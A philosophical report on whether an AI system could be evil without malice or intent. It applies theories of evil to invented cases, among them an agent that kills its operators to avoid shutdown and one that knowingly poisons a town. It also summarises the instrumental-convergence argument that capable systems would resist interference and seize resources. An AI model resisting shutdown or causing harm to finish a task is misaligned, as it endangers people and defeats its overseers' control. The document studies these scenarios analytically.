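# Can an AI system be evil without malice or intent?

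## What "evil", "malice" and "intent" mean, and six test cases

When moral philosophers discuss evil today, they mostly mean the gravest form of moral wrong. The usual examples, such as genocide, torture and slavery, are things people have done to other people. Philosophers disagree about what sets these apart from ordinary wrongs, and in particular about whether the wrongdoer must have wanted the harm. That disagreement now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because several people who warn that AI could kill on a vast scale also expect such a system to have no ill will toward its victims.

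In a 2015 Reddit exchange, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He compared humanity to an anthill flooded by the manager of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, wrote that "[t]he AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" but has other uses for your atoms, a line that appears in the forum post *But why would the AI kill us*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the thought in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject both the picture of an AI that turns vengeful over unpaid work and the picture of a runaway lawnmower that keeps going because it doesn't understand what its operators wanted. They think a sufficiently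 capable system would know what its operators wanted and not care. They expect such a system to be indifferent to people and to kill them "as a side effect or stepping stone" while it pursues something else.

Many people would hesitate to call that system evil. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, notes that people often refuse to ascribe evil, madness or immorality to machines, and often do not see an AI's faults as moral violations. Yet people do blame machines. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The literature review in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) includes an experiment in which people assigned roughly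 similar blame, and similar states of mind, to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. But blaming a system is a weaker judgment than calling it evil. People may hesitate to use the stronger word because the system has no hatred, because it never aimed at the deaths, or because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to condemn. Ordinary talk about "evil AI" does not separate these reasons.

### Broad and narrow evil

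The word "evil" has two senses. In the broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), evil is anything bad at all, including a toothache or a harmless lie. Philosophers divide evils in this sense by origin into moral and natural ones. Moral evils, such as murder and lying, result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, meaning beings whose acts can be right or wrong and who can answer for them. Natural evils, such as hurricanes and toothaches, have other causes. A harm caused by negligence is therefore a moral evil even if nobody wanted it.

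The broad sense belongs mainly to theology, where the "problem of evil" is how a good and all-powerful God could permit so much suffering. Outside theology, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* observes, many people are reluctant to call a hurricane or a disease evil. The line between natural and moral evil can shift when we trace the causes further back. For example, a famine looks natural until we learn that human emissions changed the climate that produced it. A death caused by an AI system is an evil in the broad sense, whatever one thinks about machines, but whether it is a natural or a moral evil may depend on what the people who built and ran the system did.

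From here on, this report uses "evil" in the narrow sense, which covers only the most despicable acts, characters and events. The philosopher Marcus Singer called it "the worst possible term of opprobrium imaginable". Because the narrow sense condemns, philosophers normally reserve it for moral agents and what they do. A rattlesnake that kills someone, for example, does no evil. If human beings are the only moral agents, then only they can do evil, and philosophers dispute whether any AI system could be a moral agent. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of the concept, Chignell (2019) asks whether talk of evil makes sense without "someone who acts with intention", and whether an asteroid that destroyed everything could be evil. He also notes that novelists and film-makers freely cast whales, serpents and crows as evil, which suggests that the restriction to moral agents is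 firmer in philosophy than in the imagination.

Even within the narrow sense, people use "evil" differently. Some take it to imply that the wrongdoer was malevolent, while others think a person can do evil from many motives, including good ones. The main theories also disagree about motive. Some require a bad motive, while others require only that a proper restraint was missing. Hannah Arendt traced great crimes to thoughtlessness, and Claudia Card focused on the harm and the lack of any excuse for it.

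"Evil" can also describe an act, a character or an institution, and it can apply to one without applying to the others. Most theorists hold that an evil person is someone who often does evil acts or is disposed to do them. On that view, a person can do one evil thing without being evil. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, ordinary volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a researcher told them to, and few philosophers conclude that the volunteers were evil people. Critics of the majority view describe a sadist who is too cowardly or incompetent to hurt anyone, and who seems to have an evil character despite having done nothing evil.

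An evil institution may be an organisation or a social practice such as slavery. An organisation can do evil only if it is morally responsible for what it does. Some institutional harms are hard to trace to anybody. Arendt's early work on totalitarianism described an evil for which no individual or collection of individuals was fully responsible.

### The ladder of mental states

Theories of evil disagree about how much the wrongdoer's state of mind matters. The possible states can be ordered from wanting the harm to having no reason to expect it.

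| State of mind | What it involves | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Wanting another's harm for its own sake, or out of hatred or pleasure in it | A torturer hurts his victim because he enjoys the pain |
| Intention, as an end | Aiming at the outcome as the thing ultimately wanted | An executioner kills a murderer solely because he thinks the man deserves to die, and feels no hatred |
| Intention, as a means | Aiming at the outcome because it serves something else | A bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will |
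| Foresight | Expecting the outcome without aiming at it | A bomber destroys an arms factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die |
| Recklessness | Consciously running a serious and unjustifiable risk | A driver whose brakes have been failing all week takes the car out anyway |
| Negligence | Missing such a risk when one should have noticed it | A driver has not thought about his brakes in ten years, and they fail |
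| Non-culpable ignorance | Having no good reason to expect the harm | A man fires into bushes on a private estate and hits somebody hiding there |

The top two rungs are close together. The executioner wants a death, but he wants it as justice and would stop if he learned that the prisoner was innocent, whereas the torturer's wish doesn't depend on the victim's guilt. The shooting on the bottom rung comes from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, and philosophers use it to show when ignorance excuses. Since Aristotle, they have added that the ignorance must not be the person's own fault, so it does not excuse someone who deliberately avoids asking a question that would bring bad news.

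Much of the ladder comes from criminal law. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for US state legislatures, defines four kinds of culpability. A person acts purposely when causing the result is his "conscious object", whether as an end or a means. He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have been aware of one. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Where a statute prescribes no state of mind, recklessness is enough to convict. Ignorance is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires.

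LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with a woman who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to kill two of its hundred passengers. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she does not want the others to die but has no doubt that they will.

None of the Code's levels of culpability requires malice. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, under the Code's approach legislatures drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly" because they have no fixed meaning. An old Oregon statute, for example, defined malice as a "wish to vex, annoy or injure another person", which prosecutors could prove or the law could presume. Drafters revising Oregon's code complained that this definition was either far too narrow or made sense only to someone who knew the whole history of the law of murder. A lawyer may therefore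 use "malice" without meaning hatred. Here the word has its everyday meaning, as given in the table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention separates three uses of the word: an intention for the future, the further intention with which somebody acts, and doing a thing intentionally. The ladder relies mostly on the second, which is the purpose of the act as the agent sees it.

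Ethicists have long distinguished harm intended as a means from harm foreseen as a side effect. Under the doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a grave harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The two bombers in the table are a standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Even defenders of the doctrine require that the good outweigh the harm and that the agent try to minimize the harm, so foreseeing a harm without intending it is not an excuse on its own. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Some opponents deny that the distinction ever matters morally.

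Observers also have trouble applying it neutrally. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. People tend to see the death as a side effect if he did it to save five lives, but are more inclined to say that he meant to kill if he did it to save a rare wildflower. The size of the harm can also affect how people judge the agent's state of mind. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but gave much more weight to the outcome when they assigned blame and punishment. In some of this work, people who heard of a severe harm inferred that the agent had been more careless. After an AI catastrophe, many observers would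 therefore probably attribute a worse state of mind to the system than if the same conduct had done less harm.

### Malice and intent are separate questions

A person can intend a death without malice. The bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will may have nothing against them, and may regret that his plan requires their deaths. Malice can also exist without intent. The second bomber might hate the people who live beside the arms factory and be delighted that they will die. He would then want their deaths without intending them, because he chose the target for its military value and would have bombed it even if the streets had been empty.

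So saying that an AI system would have no malice leaves open whether it would intend harm. In their remarks, Hawking and Yudkowsky deny that the system would feel hatred, but not that it might kill on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase covers both deaths that are side effects, which are at most foreseen, and deaths that are stepping stones, which are intended.

### Six invented cases

All six cases are invented, and in each the harm is grave. Each case specifies the states of mind in advance, because people tend to infer them from the outcome. "Knows", "aims" and "seeks" mean what they would mean if applied to a person, although whether AI systems have such states is contested. An "agent" here is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks on its own.

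- **MISTAKE.** An AI system controls a regional power grid. It overloads a line that it does not know is faulty, a hospital loses electricity, and patients die. Whether the people who installed the system should have found the fault is an open question.
- **SIDE EFFECT.** A company sets an agent to maximise the output of a chemical plant. The agent knows that its plan will poison a town's water, and goes ahead. The poisoning contributes nothing to output.
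- **MEANS.** An agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down, which would leave its task unfinished. It kills them to prevent this. It has no grudge against them.
- **ORDERS.** An official instructs an agent to draw up a list of a regime's opponents and have them killed. The agent compiles the list and carries out the killings. It has nothing against the people on it, and with different instructions it would have done something else.
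- **MALICE.** A model seeks human suffering for its own sake. The suffering serves no further goal, and nobody asked for it.
- **NO SINGLE CAUSE.** Many AI systems, belonging to different firms, set wages, rents, food prices and the terms of loans. Each acts acceptably when judged alone. Together they deprive a large number of people of the means of subsistence.

A simple test for telling SIDE EFFECT from MEANS is whether the plan would still work if the harm did not happen. In SIDE EFFECT, the chemical plant would produce just as much if the town's water stayed clean, whereas in MEANS the agent's plan depends on what happens to the operators. A critic might reply that even this agent needs the operators only to be unable to reach the switch, so their deaths are also a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Warren Quinn proposes looking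 at the victims rather than the harm, and asking whether the agent deliberately involved them in something to further its purpose through their involvement. The operators would meet that description even if their deaths were not strictly needed. MEANS avoids the problem because the case is defined so that the agent's plan calls for the operators to be dead.

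## The view that evil needs a bad motive

Marcus Singer stated the motive view bluntly in 2004: "Evil deeds must flow from evil motives." On this view, nobody can do evil by accident or through thoughtlessness, however terrible the result. Singer added that the view might not be widely accepted. The agent in MEANS kills its operators on purpose but bears them no grudge, so whether it does evil on this view depends on what makes a motive bad. Some philosophers require a love of wrongdoing as such, which few murderers would have. Others require only that the agent want a serious harm for the sake of something that isn't worth it.

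### The case for looking at motives

Evil shocks people in a way that routine crime doesn't, and Colin McGinn, in *A Theory of Evil*, thinks the motive explains why. A thief wants what most people want and is merely unscrupulous about getting it. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, sets out to ruin a man without regard for his own gain, and McGinn remarks that a career criminal would find him irrational. We expect people to pursue something good, if only for themselves, so someone who aims to destroy what is good seems monstrous.

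Requiring a bad motive also separates evil from natural disaster. Nobody wills an earthquake, so McGinn calls "natural evil" an oxymoron unless some agent is behind the event. But philosophers who define evil by its harm can make the same distinction, because they also require a culpable wrongdoer.

A harder test compares evil with a culpable wrong that does just as much damage, such as this case from Paul Formosa's *A Conception of Evil* (2008). Dave, who normally never drinks, hears that his closest friend has died, gets very drunk in a bar and drives home. His driving makes another car swerve and hit a tree, killing the family of five inside. The next day he is overwhelmed by guilt and remorse. Dave had no excuse and the harm was immense, yet many people would call what he did very wrong but not evil. If they are right, the amount of culpable harm alone doesn't determine whether an act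 is evil. The example doesn't show that evil always needs a bad motive. Formosa concludes only that the wrongdoer's psychology is relevant, and he warns that intuitions about evil are often too vague and varied to support fine distinctions.

Most philosophers who want to keep the word "evil" hold that evil differs from ordinary wrongdoing in kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Calder argues that an evildoer must intend the victim to suffer significant harm, whereas ordinary wrongdoers can lie, cheat or take wrongful risks without meaning to hurt anybody. Luke Russell disagrees and thinks an evil act is just a very wrong one. If so, a bad motive could make an act worse, but an act might be wrong enough to be evil without one.

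### Doing wrong because it is wrong

Augustine's *Confessions* contains a famous illustration of the most demanding version of the motive view. Augustine recalls that one night in his sixteenth year, he and some friends robbed a pear tree, although he had plenty of better pears. The boys ate a few and threw the rest to pigs. Looking back, he could find "no inducement to evil but the evil itself".

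Augustine found this hard to believe, because he thought nobody would commit murder out of sheer delight in murder. He wrote that even Catiline, a Roman conspirator known for pointless cruelty, committed crimes to gain honours and power. Augustine also admitted that he would not have robbed the tree alone, which suggests that he wanted the company, but he then took that back and wrote that the companionship was nothing.

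In *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Immanuel Kant argued that people always act either on the moral law or on self-love, and that only a devil could do wrong just because it is wrong. His argument is about human beings, so it doesn't rule out a machine that does wrong for that reason.

Kant's own idea of evil is much broader. Anyone whose will is not fully good has an evil will, and he distinguished three grades of corruption. Imagine three people who each find a lost wallet:

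- **Frailty.** Someone means to return the wallet because that is right, but gives in and keeps it.
- **Impurity.** Someone returns it partly because that is right and partly in hope of a reward.
- **Perversity, or wickedness.** Someone puts self-love ahead of morality, and returns the wallet only because it will make him look honest.

Kant ranked impurity as worse than frailty, even though the frail person does wrong and the impure person does right, because the frail person at least tried to act for the right reason. He thought perversity was the worst evil a human being is capable of, and a person can have a perverse will without ever doing anything wrong. Most recent theorists therefore think Kant's theory is of little use for picking out the worst acts and people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, on Kant's theory a man who tells the truth to protect his reputation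 and a man who tortures for pleasure would have equally evil wills.

Roy Perrett holds that an evil act must be "a wrongdoing which is done because it is wrong" (quoted in Łukomska 2022, *Moral Evil as a “Thick” Ethical Concept*), a motive that Kant thought impossible. Łukomska finds this hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a responsible agent, who chooses what she thinks best. If someone wants a thing because she believes it is wrong, we may wonder whether she is responsible for what she does.

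Even if people can do wrong because it is wrong, that motive fits the clear cases of evil badly. It can be present in trivial acts and absent from dreadful ones. Formosa quotes Russell's example of people who shoplift "out of a defiant desire to do what is morally wrong", and Augustine's theft is much the same. Formosa also imagines a man who tortures hundreds of children to extract ransom from their parents. If he does it out of greed, he isn't doing it because it is wrong, so he doesn't meet Perrett's condition. MALICE would not obviously meet it either, because that model seeks suffering for its own sake, which is different from seeking it because it is wrong.

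### Taking pleasure in it

In *Calibrating Evil* (2002), Hillel Steiner replaces the love of wrongdoing with enjoyment, defining evil acts as wrong acts "that are pleasurable for their doers". He reaches this definition by treating evil as the mirror image of right acts that go beyond duty and are painful to perform, such as giving up something precious for a stranger. The definition needs a condition that Hazlett adds in *Non-Moral Evil*, that the pleasure must come from the wrongness of the act. Otherwise, a burglary would count as evil if the burglar enjoyed the exercise.

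Critics argue that the definition is both too narrow and too broad. Suppose a serial killer tortures and kills his victims but gets no pleasure from it. Calder thinks he is plainly an evildoer, and it is hard to see why his victims' families should revise their opinion of him on learning that he did not enjoy it. Russell objects that people can enjoy telling a white lie, which nobody would call evil. Steiner can answer Russell because he allows that evil comes in degrees, so an enjoyable white lie could be very slightly evil. But then "evil" is no longer reserved for the gravest wrongs, and this answer does not address the case of the serial killer.

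McGinn took a related view in a 1997 book, but about character rather than acts. He wrote that an evil person "derives pleasure from pain and pain from pleasure". This covers sadism and malicious envy, two of the most familiar forms of evil. Calder objected in 2003 that a person who routinely ran down pedestrians out of indifference to their well-being, feeling nothing about it, would still seem evil. He also described a man who can't help feeling pleasure at other people's pain and is horrified by this pleasure. Calder thought that calling him evil would be like blaming someone for a knee-jerk reflex.

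Applied to AI, these accounts make evil depend on a condition that has little to do with how dangerous a system is. A system that feels nothing takes no pleasure in anything, so on Steiner's definition it could not do evil even if it deliberately caused human misery for years. The pedestrian case suggests that pleasure is the wrong thing to emphasize.

In his later *A Theory of Evil*, McGinn leaves pleasure out and defines evil as the intentional destruction of something the agent recognises as good, when no greater good justifies the loss. A dentist who hurts a patient therefore does no evil. McGinn doubts that animals can do evil, because they lack the concepts of goodness and destruction. An AI system would also need those concepts to do evil.

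McGinn also holds that the destruction must be an end in itself. A robber who twists a victim's arm to get a wallet commits a crime, but he would happily have taken the money without hurting anyone. If he hits the victim on the head with a brick when twisting an arm would have been enough, he destroys more good than he had to for the theft, and McGinn calls that evil. The agent in MEANS resembles the robber who only twists an arm. It kills because its plan requires the deaths, and it would presumably not have harmed the operators if they had left it running.

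McGinn's own examples cast doubt on this verdict. He counts Macbeth as evil for murdering King Duncan, whom Macbeth likes and admires, to advance his ambitions. He says the same of a university administrator who knowingly ruins an innocent professor to score political points. Both destroy a good as a means. McGinn concedes that "some evil is instrumental" and that such cases shade into ordinary crime, but if Macbeth is evil, it isn't clear why the agent in MEANS is not.

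### Malevolence and excess

John Kekes holds in *The Roots of Evil* (2005) that an act is evil if and only if the agent has a malevolent motive, the act causes serious and excessive harm, and there is no morally acceptable excuse. Excuses include self-defence, deserved punishment, unavoidable accident and ignorance that is not the agent's fault. The harm condition excludes small wrongs, such as taking apples or pears from someone else's tree, an example given in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this account, a malevolent bomber whose device fails to explode has not done an evil act either, because he has caused no harm.

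"Excessive" means more than the evildoer's ends require. Kekes gives the example of a robber who takes a victim's money at gunpoint, which is morally bad, and then tortures, mutilates and murders him, which is evil. Taken literally, this definition would imply that a killer who murders only as many people as his plan needs is not evil. But Kekes also says that evil goes far beyond what any reasonable nonmoral aim would need, so he can reply that a plan requiring a massacre is hardly reasonable.

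The malevolence condition is harder to defend. Kekes himself names faith, ideology, ambition, honour, envy and boredom among the motives of evil, and Formosa points out that a man who kills from faith or boredom is not malevolent in any normal sense. One answer draws on Kekes's explanation, reported in Adam Morton's critical notice of the book, that people find meaning in certain beliefs and projects, and that the passions protecting these can turn against others. A crusader's faith could in this way become hatred of heretics, which is malevolent, though the answer fits boredom less well.

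Kekes also thinks that the quantity or cruelty of the harm can reveal ill will. This is a fair inference about people, who seldom torture children without feeling hatred, but a poor one about an AI system, which might do enormous damage simply because avoiding it is not among its aims. If malevolence has its usual meaning, then on Kekes's 2005 account the agents in SIDE EFFECT and MEANS do no evil, because neither bears anyone ill will. Kekes, who had allowed for evil that nobody chose in earlier work, would still hold evildoers responsible for some harm they did not intend, for instance when they lacked knowledge they ought to have had. But his theory requires malevolence toward the victims as well as responsibility for the harm, so being responsible would not be enough to make these agents evildoers.

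### Calder's test

Calder argues that evil requires a bad motive but not ill will. (He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on evil, which reports many of the objections above, so he is describing a dispute he takes part in.) In the 2015 version of his account, the agent must desire, for the sake of an unworthy goal, either the victim's significant harm or "states of affairs inconsistent with the absence of this harm".

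Whether a goal is unworthy depends on a comparison between two outcomes. If V stands for how good a state of affairs is, a goal is unworthy when

V(goal reached and harm done) ≤ V(goal not reached and harm averted).

A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life has a worthy goal, because the patient is better off losing a leg than dying. A torturer who hurts people for fun does not, because his enjoyment and their agony together are worse than neither. The formula concerns what would be better, not what the agent prefers, so an AI system's goal would not be worthy just because the system ranked chemical output above human lives.

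Calder's account doesn't depend on which motive the agent has. Greed, ambition and obedience can all lead somebody to want a serious harm for too little in return. Calder therefore doesn't have to list the evil motives, and Formosa thinks any such list would be incomplete or arbitrary.

**MEANS.** Suppose that the unfinished task is an audit of a company's accounts.

1. Compare the outcomes. In one, the audit is complete and the operators are dead. In the other, the audit is incomplete and they are alive. The second is clearly better, so the goal is unworthy.
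2. Ask what the agent desired. Its plan called for the operators' deaths, so it wanted them dead, though only as a means.

The agent meets both parts of Calder's condition, so it does evil, assuming it is responsible for its act, even if it feels no hatred or enjoyment.

The result can change with the task. If the agent was about to release a vaccine that would save thousands of lives, and a shutdown would have permanently prevented the release, then the outcome in which the operators die might be better overall and the goal worthy. The formula's weakness is that it compares only two outcomes and leaves out a third, in which the agent explains itself, the operators wait and nobody dies. Read literally, it implies that an agent could kill needlessly for a good enough goal without doing evil. Calder could reply that the agent does not really want a needless death for the sake of the vaccine,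 but an agent might well choose killing because it is quicker. Kekes's requirement that the harm be excessive handles this case better.

**SIDE EFFECT.** The comparison is again easy.

1. Compare the outcomes. Maximum output with a poisoned town is worse than lower output with clean water, so the goal is unworthy.
2. Ask what the agent desired. It did not want the poisoning, which did nothing for output. What remains is whether it wanted something inconsistent with the town's being unharmed.

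The answer depends on what "inconsistent" means. If it means logically inconsistent, the agent does no evil, because there is no contradiction in a plant running at full capacity beside a clean river. If it means inconsistent given how the world works, the answer depends on the plant. If a filter would have kept the water clean without reducing output, the agent's goal was compatible with an unharmed town, and the agent merely chose a bad way to achieve it. If the plant cannot reach maximum output without fouling the water, the agent's goal cannot be achieved without the harm, and the agent does evil.

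Another complication is whether to look at the agent's goal or its plan. Even if a filter was available, the agent wanted to carry out a particular plan that would poison the town. If wanting the plan is enough to count as desiring the harm, then nearly every harm an agent foresees and accepts is one it desired in Calder's sense, and little distinction remains between desiring a harm and foreseeing it.

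The causal reading seems better. Calder's driver wants to go where pedestrians happen to be standing, not to hurt them, so he can count as acting on an evil desire only because he can't get what he wants without hitting them. However, SIDE EFFECT, which is evil on the causal reading, would not be evil under Calder's 2013 requirement that the evildoer *intend* significant harm, because the agent only foresees the poisoning. MEANS is evil on either wording.

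So a philosopher can hold that evil requires a bad motive and still condemn an agent that has no malice, as long as the agent has desires. Whether AI models have desires is disputed. If a system only behaves as if it wanted to finish the audit, it has no desires that could meet Calder's condition, and causing the operators' deaths would not be an evil act on its part.

Calder applies a similar idea to evil character. He holds that a person is evil if he regularly has desires of this sort, whether or not he acts on them. By that standard, a model that kept wanting people's deaths for trivial ends could be evil even if its safeguards had always prevented it from hurting anyone. Critics ask why a harmless agent should deserve the worst condemnation. One reply is that such desires usually lead most people to do serious harm, though a model behind reliable safeguards might be an exception. Another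 is that judgments of character are about what goes on inside an agent, not its effects. Daniel Haybron responds that if the inside is what matters, feelings should presumably count as well as motives.

In 2022 Calder added the condition that to do evil, rather than be complicit in it, an agent must be close to the victim or the harm, whether socially, physically or through its own agency. An AI system that devised and carried out a plan to poison a town's water would probably be close enough through its agency, even if it ran in a distant data centre and had no social or physical tie to the town.

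Hazlett divides wickedness into inversion, in which harm or wrongdoing attracts a person, and indifference, in which it fails to put him off. Steiner's enjoyment of wrongdoing is a clear case of inversion, while Calder's driver is indifferent. Even Singer, who insists on evil motives, counts it as evil to inflict suffering deliberately "without caring". He also discusses a case in Texas in which neighbours heard two captive women screaming all day and did nothing, and judges that if the neighbours were not evil, they were at least wicked. They did not want the women to suffer, but they did not care enough to pick up the telephone. Eve Garrard and Adam Morton base their accounts of evil on failures of this general kind.

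## The view that indifference is enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Eve Garrard's theory of evil with a case that Peter Singer published in 1972. Someone walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would save the child but spoil the walker's clothes. On Garrard's theory, the wish to stay clean isn't a reason for anything while the child is drowning. This is a stronger claim than most people would make, which is that the child matters far more than the clothes.

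### Silencing

Garrard describes the wish to stay clean as "silenced." A *metaphysical silencer* is a reason so weighty that it objectively removes the force of some other consideration. A *psychological silencer* has this effect in a particular person's mind, whether or not it should. In a virtuous person the two match, so she sees the child and doesn't think about her clothes. Garrard's evildoer walks on because he wants to stay clean, and the child's danger, which should have silenced that wish, is itself silenced in his mind.

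He needn't hate the child, enjoy the drowning or be unaware of it. Cole's *Deliver us from Evil* quotes Garrard's description of an evildoer who "just couldn't see that as a reason for him to desist", where "that" is his victims' suffering. He may know that they suffer. Similarly, the agent in SIDE EFFECT knows that its plan will poison the town, but this doesn't affect what it does. The grid system in MISTAKE isn't indifferent in this way, because it doesn't know about the faulty line and so has no warning to ignore.

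Unlike Kekes, Garrard doesn't require ill will. On her account, the agents in SIDE EFFECT and MEANS both do evil if they are responsible for their acts and act for a reason that their victims' lives ought to silence. Finishing an audit is plainly such a reason, but saving thousands of people with a vaccine is not, because it remains a serious reason even when the operators' lives are at stake.

Phillip Cole, a political theorist who doubts that the concept of evil is useful, objects that the blindness fully explains the act and that the word "evil" adds nothing to the explanation. But even if the blindness fully explains the act, it could also be what makes the act so bad.

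### Missing barriers

Adam Morton places the failure before any weighing of reasons. The idea of killing a colleague usually doesn't occur to decent people, so they don't have to decide against it. Morton sets out his "barrier theory" in a chapter of *On Evil* (2004). By his definition, quoted in *A Conception of Evil*, an act is evil when it comes from "a strategy or learned procedure" that lets a person deliberate without the barriers against harming or humiliating others that should have been there.

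Morton's later paper *Empathy for the devil* (2011) gives an invented example of how someone gets past such a barrier. A man with a violent temper is annoyed by a co-worker's slowness. Then he smells the co-worker's aftershave, notices his manicured hands, starts shouting insults about "pretty boys" and attacks him. The aftershave has nothing to do with the work, but the man's contempt for it gets him past the barrier when irritation alone had not.

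But crossing a barrier is not always evil. In the same paper, Morton describes a woman whose husband has beaten her for years. She points a gun at his head, hesitates for what feels like hours, and shoots. Morton supposes that she had better alternatives, so that the barriers were "rightly placed" and should have stopped her. He still treats her differently from people who commit atrocities. Under his definition, the reason may be that she struggled against her inhibitions and had no practised way around them.

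The theory leaves largely open what damages the barriers. Morton (2005), in *Atrocity, Banality, Self-Deception*, doubts that serial killers and advocates of genocide have much in common psychologically, and wants a concept of evil that allows for many different causes. This openness about causes makes the barrier theory easier to extend to AI systems than a theory that requires hatred or pleasure.

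But some of Morton's own examples count against calling indifferent systems evil. In *Bad versus Evil*, a talk he gave while preparing to write the book, he describes a businessman who thinks people owe each other nothing beyond what they have agreed to. The businessman buys an invention that makes most products with almost no human labour, and millions lose their jobs. "Tough, that's business," he says. Morton thinks this is wrong, perhaps very wrong, but not evil, and the first thing he finds missing is malice. He reaches a similar verdict on an imaginary President Truman who bombs Japanese cities after dismissing less deadly options on poor grounds, and who regrets the deaths as an unavoidable side effect.

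Later in the talk, Morton imagines someone who sells a food additive or infant formula knowing that it will kill millions. He says this "could rank high on evil" if we fill in the details correctly, but he doesn't say which details. The agent in SIDE EFFECT looks more like this seller than like the businessman, because it poisons people rather than merely leaving them without work. It also has no regrets, unlike the imaginary Truman. The talk leaves unclear whether Morton would consider the agent evil.

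The talk also separates evil from wrongness: "Sometimes one act can be more evil than another, but less wrong." A child who watches with delight as a teacher sits on a tack does something slightly evil and not very wrong. An official who bungles a famine relief project because he stays up drinking and playing cards may let thousands starve without doing anything evil. Morton suggests we might have more reason to exile the official than the bandits who steal the relief planes' fuel, since we can buy off or frighten the bandits. So even if an AI system's indifference fell short of evil, what it did could be more wrong than many evil acts.

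Laurence Thomas writes that a normal person's moral sensibilities "would get in the way" of doing a seriously harmful act, and that an evildoer's don't. But he also believes that evildoers delight in causing harm or hate their victims. An indifferent system would fit the first part of this description but not the second, so on Thomas's view indifference is not enough.

Matthew Kramer, in a book on the ethics of capital punishment, instead traces evil acts to sadism, heartlessness or recklessness. Only the sadist has to want anybody to suffer. Formosa replies that some evil acts come from anger or fear. That may be true of people, but it doesn't change the verdict on a heartless system. By including recklessness, Kramer sets a lower mental requirement for evil than Garrard does. If the grid system in MISTAKE had known there was a serious chance of a fault somewhere on the network and had run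 the lines at full load anyway, it might count as reckless, even though it didn't know which line would fail.

### Why an indifferent machine might do harm

The first detailed accounts of how an advanced AI could be dangerous were mostly about indifference. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter from the same year, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you. He compared people who expect it to do either to the artists of old science-fiction magazine covers, who drew bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses and forgot that an alien would have no reason to find a human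 woman attractive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable system could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Whatever the goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources. There are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to be shut down.
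3. So systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to resist interference and to gather energy, materials and computing power. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
4. People use those resources too, and people can interfere. A system that gives their welfare no weight has no reason to spare them when sparing them costs it anything.

No step in the argument involves malice. The third step leads to MEANS when the system removes people who might stop it, and to SIDE EFFECT when it takes or spoils something people need. The first step matters because it counters the hopeful reply that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to see that people matter. The system might see this and be unmoved, much as Garrard's evildoer is.

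The argument shows what a certain kind of agent would have reason to do, but not that developers will build one. Omohundro described tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. All three authors wrote before large language models existed and pictured a system that consistently pursues a goal. The argument does not establish how closely current systems match that description.

### A worked illustration

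Some invented numbers make it easier to compare indifference with malice. Suppose an agent ranks its plans by

score = G + w × H,

where G is how well the plan achieves the agent's goal, H is the change in human welfare, and w is the weight that the agent gives to welfare. It has three plans. Plan P achieves 10 units of the goal and lowers welfare by 1,000. Plan Q achieves 9.9 and harms nobody. Plan R achieves only 9 and lowers welfare by 3,000. The table gives the scores for four agents that differ only in w.

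| Agent | w | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 | P |
| Faintly concerned | 0.00005 | 9.95 | 9.9 | 8.85 | P |
| Concerned | 0.001 | 9 | 9.9 | 6 | Q |
| Malicious | −0.001 | 11 | 9.9 | 12 | R |

Only the malicious agent gives up part of its goal to do more harm. The indifferent agent does a great deal of harm for a gain of 0.1, or one per cent of what it could achieve. It would have done none if Q had been slightly better.

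An agent's choice alone is little evidence of its motive. An agent switches from P to Q only when w rises above 0.0001, and from P to R only when w falls below −0.0005. Every agent in between picks P, including some that are mildly malicious but not enough to choose R.

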